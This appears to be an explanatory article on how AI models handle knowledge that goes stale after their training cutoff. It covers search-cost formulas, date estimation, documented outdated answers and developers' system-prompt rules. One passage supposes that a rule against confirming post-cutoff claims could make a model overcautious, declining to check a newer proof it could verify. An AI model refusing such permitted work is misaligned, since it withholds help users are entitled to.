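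Whether to check depends on the cost as well as the risk. If a search costs c and an outdated answer costs the user H, a search that always finds the current answer pays off when H · s > c, which happens once

t > −ln(1 − c/H) / ρ.

Suppose a search costs 2 cents, including the value of the time spent waiting. If a mistake costs 20 cents, as it might in a pub quiz, the assistant should start checking the name of the newest model eight days after the cutoff, the minister after five months and the safety limit after about two years. If a mistake costs €20, even the safety limit is worth checking after a week. Models are usually released months after their cutoff, so a search looks worthwhile for nearly every question that matters.

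But searches also do damage, as Ahmed and colleagues found when outdated documents replaced correct answers. Let g be the chance that a search corrects an outdated answer and e the chance that it spoils a current one. Leaving costs aside, searching improves accuracy only if

s · g > (1 − s) · e.

Six months after the cutoff, with g at 90%, searching for the safety limit helps only if it spoils fewer than 2.3% of current answers. Searching for the name of the newest model helps no matter how many current answers it spoils. An assistant can therefore use almost any recent page for a fast-changing fact, but for a slow-changing one it should go to an official source or keep the answer it has.

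### Working out today's date

All these calculations need t, the time since the cutoff. If the prompt doesn't contain the current date, a model has to estimate it from

today = training cutoff + time until release + time since release.

The time between a model's training cutoff and its release varies. It was about four months for Claude Sonnet 4, which had a January 2025 cutoff and came out in May 2025, and ten months for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google offered to developers in 2026, has a January 2025 cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that the delay has been shrinking, so a model that learns the typical delay from old text may overestimate it.

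Models also stay in use after newer ones appear. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* lists four newer models and says that Opus 4.7 comes from an earlier generation but remains available for people who prefer it or want to continue work they started with it.

Suppose a model's training data ends on 30 June 2026, its release is equally likely to come at any time from four to eight months later, and users ask questions evenly over the year after release. The average question then arrives 12 months after the cutoff, at the end of June 2027. The chance that a question arrives in each calendar year is as follows.

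| Year in which the user asks | Chance |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 4% |
| 2027 | 92% |
| 2028 | 4% |

A model that assumed it was still the year of its last training text would therefore be wrong 96% of the time, and 2027 is a much better guess. That guess can still be wrong, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 a little over four months after its June cutoff, and anyone who uses it in December 2026 falls into the first row. If people use a model most in the weeks after its release, the estimate should be earlier.

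If a model places its training cutoff too early, its estimate of today's date will also tend to be too early. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Grok 4 for its cutoff, it gave November 2023, a year before the date its developer, xAI, gives. A developer can prevent this error by stating the cutoff in the prompt. The Gemini 3 Flash template that Tabbit reproduces includes the sentence "Your knowledge cutoff date is January 2025." Documents in the conversation can also help a model estimate the date. If a user pastes in a news report from March 2028, today's date is almost certainly no earlier than that, and a model that gives such evidence enough weight has less reason to dismiss the report as fiction.

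### Documented errors

In an example from workplace safety, Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention, without asking directly about any regulation. The model relied on US standards with higher, less protective thresholds and gave no sign that its information might be old. Under EU rules from February 2024, 15 micrograms is the biological limit.

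The new rules came after the model's December 2023 cutoff, so they could not have been in its training data, but its answer could have named the country and year of the standards it used. Part of the error is about place, since US and EU limits differ regardless of date. The EU directive also phases in its limit and allows 30 micrograms until the end of 2028, so even someone who knows the new rules has to give a date. The question contained no word such as "current" to show that the answer might have changed. Pęzik and colleagues warn that models with search tools can also miss such questions.

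The BBC has found similar errors in chatbots' answers about news. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study* reports that ChatGPT described a Hamas leader as active months after his death. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) covers a later BBC-led study, in which chatbots struggled to keep up with new European leaders and the new pope. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, but most of these concerned sources, so the figure is a poor measure of how often answers were outdated. An assistant that never checks a slow-changing fact, such as who is pope, will be right for years and then give everyone the wrong answer once the fact changes.

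In Britain, Full Fact put the same 22 questions, on topics including voter identification and support for asylum seekers, to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on five criteria. One criterion, timeliness, covers whether an answer is current and whether the model recognises that its knowledge may be stale. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots answered many of the questions reliably but sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Such errors matter when the question is about someone's rights or entitlements.

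Search Engine World, an industry website, tested 15 AI systems in German and English on facts that had changed. *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* reports that ChatGPT gave the correct 7% tax on restaurant food in Germany when asked in German, but the old rate of 19% when asked in English. Ten of the 15 systems gave an outdated answer for the current Android version in German, and eight did in English. Not every error was a stale fact, since Perplexity put Germany's basic tax allowance at €12,816, which matches neither the 2025 nor the 2026 amount.

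The language of the available sources may explain part of the difference. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit of six chatbots in which nine of the ten most-cited websites were mainly in English, although most of the news services the questions were based on published in other languages. English pages may be slow to report a change in German tax law, which would fit the restaurant example but not the Android one, where the German answers were worse.

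These reports document wrong answers, but none tracks what happened to users who acted on them, so we don't know how much outdated answers have harmed people's finances or health.

### What models believe about AI

Claims about AI go out of date faster than claims about most subjects. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. A model whose training data ends in April 2026 can have learned only the early scores. It would be wrong if it said in December that AI systems fail ARC-AGI-3 almost completely, but it could still truthfully say that frontier models scored under 1% in March 2026.

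Forecasts about AI go out of date in the same way. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, shortened its timelines in November 2026. Any model trained before then would still give the older, longer forecast as the group's current view.

What a language model learns in training about language models describes its predecessors, because reviews and test results of a model appear only after its training. An assistant asked what language models can do might therefore say that a task is beyond current AI when the assistant itself could do it. It might also write a program that calls a model that its developer has withdrawn.

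No one seems to have published a systematic test of what models believe about current AI. The nearest evidence is anecdotal, such as Gemini 3's reasoning that GPT-5 was imaginary. Researchers could ask a model which models are newest, what they score on well-known benchmarks and which famous problems AI has solved, including the exponent of matrix multiplication. They would then compare each answer with the truth at the model's cutoff and today. They could also have a model predict whether it will succeed at certain tasks and then attempt them, which would show whether old descriptions of AI lower its estimate of its own abilities.

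Developers correct some of these beliefs by hand. On 30 October 2026, the system prompt for Claude Opus 5 listed Fable 5.1 among Anthropic's most recent models, and on 9 November Anthropic changed this to Fable 5.2. Handwritten updates can go stale too. The November prompt quotes an older blog post that calls Opus 5 Anthropic's "next-most-capable model" after Fable 5, although the prompt also lists the newer Opus 5.5. It gives no date for a change in how Anthropic routes certain questions, describing it only as "very recent".

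### What developers tell their models to say

Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, includes the same instruction as the Opus 5 prompt, to answer like a well-informed person from the time of the cutoff. It also distinguishes several situations involving old information.

- If a user asks about current news or an officeholder, Claude gives its latest information from before the cutoff, notes that it may be outdated and points to web search.
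- If an event may have happened after the cutoff, Claude says that it often can't know either way.
- If a user makes a claim about a later event, Claude neither confirms nor denies it unless it can search.
- If the cutoff has no bearing on the question, Claude doesn't mention it.

The first of these rules produces something close to the dated statement about the bridge, and the last one excludes the blanket disclaimer. The rule against confirming or denying claims from after the cutoff should prevent arguments like the one Andrej Karpathy had with Gemini 3 about what year it was. It could also make Claude too cautious, for example when a user presents a mathematical proof from after the cutoff that Claude could check itself.

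Anthropic requires the model to check some facts before answering, such as the dose of an over-the-counter medicine for a child. When a user who isn't a health professional asks for one, Anthropic tells the model in the Opus 5 prompt to find the product's label and confirm it against an official copy. If the model has no web search, it must not give a number from memory. Anthropic's stated reason is that doses depend on the child's weight and the product, and a small error can harm an infant or toddler, so the rule is as much about high stakes as about old information.

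The same prompt corrects one stale fact by telling Claude to recommend the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead of NEDA's, which no longer works. The programmer Simon Willison suggests reading a system prompt as a list of things the model did before its developer told it not to. On that reading, Claude had been sending people in distress to a disconnected helpline, but Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened.

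Anthropic publishes the prompts for only some chats with web search turned off, and chats with search use other versions. The published rules therefore apply where dated statements matter most, but they don't show how Anthropic tells Claude to decide when to search.

OpenAI's document lists outdated information as one cause of uncertainty and tells the assistant to first use tools, where appropriate, to become more confident. As a rule of thumb, the assistant should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should change what the user does, and more explicitly when the stakes are high. It should use ordinary phrases such as "if my information is up to date" and avoid percentages unless asked for them. An assistant that follows this advice could use the staleness formula to decide whether to warn the user, but it wouldn't normally show them the result.

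Google's template for Gemini 3 Flash supplies both the year and the cutoff, so the model can work out how old its information is.

All these documents describe how models are meant to behave. Full Fact found outdated answers in the autumn of 2026, long after OpenAI had published its rules. Its results don't show whether the models broke their instructions or failed to detect that the facts could have changed.

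### Whether users notice the warnings

No published study seems to have examined how people respond to warnings about the age of an answer. The closest evidence is a survey about trust in general, reported in *Brits believe the bots even though they spout nonsense*, in which the consumer organisation Which? questioned more than 4,000 UK adults. Of those who answered its question about trust, 47% said they trusted AI answers to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, rising to 65% among frequent users. When Which? tested six chatbots on 40 consumer questions, Perplexity scored about 71%, ChatGPT about 64% and Meta AI just over 50%. People who trust these answers may overlook a warning or welcome one, and the survey can't show which.

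An experiment could test which of the four kinds of answer prompts people to look up facts that have changed. Researchers would give each participant one kind of answer and a decision that depends on a fact, such as whether to travel to a museum. For half of the participants, the fact would have changed since the assistant's cutoff. A useful warning should increase lookups much more in this half than in the other. A blanket disclaimer would probably increase them equally in both halves or, after enough repetitions, in neither. The dated statement could do better if people notice that a date is old or that a deadline has passed, but they might also read "as of June 2026" as a sign of precision and trust the answer more.
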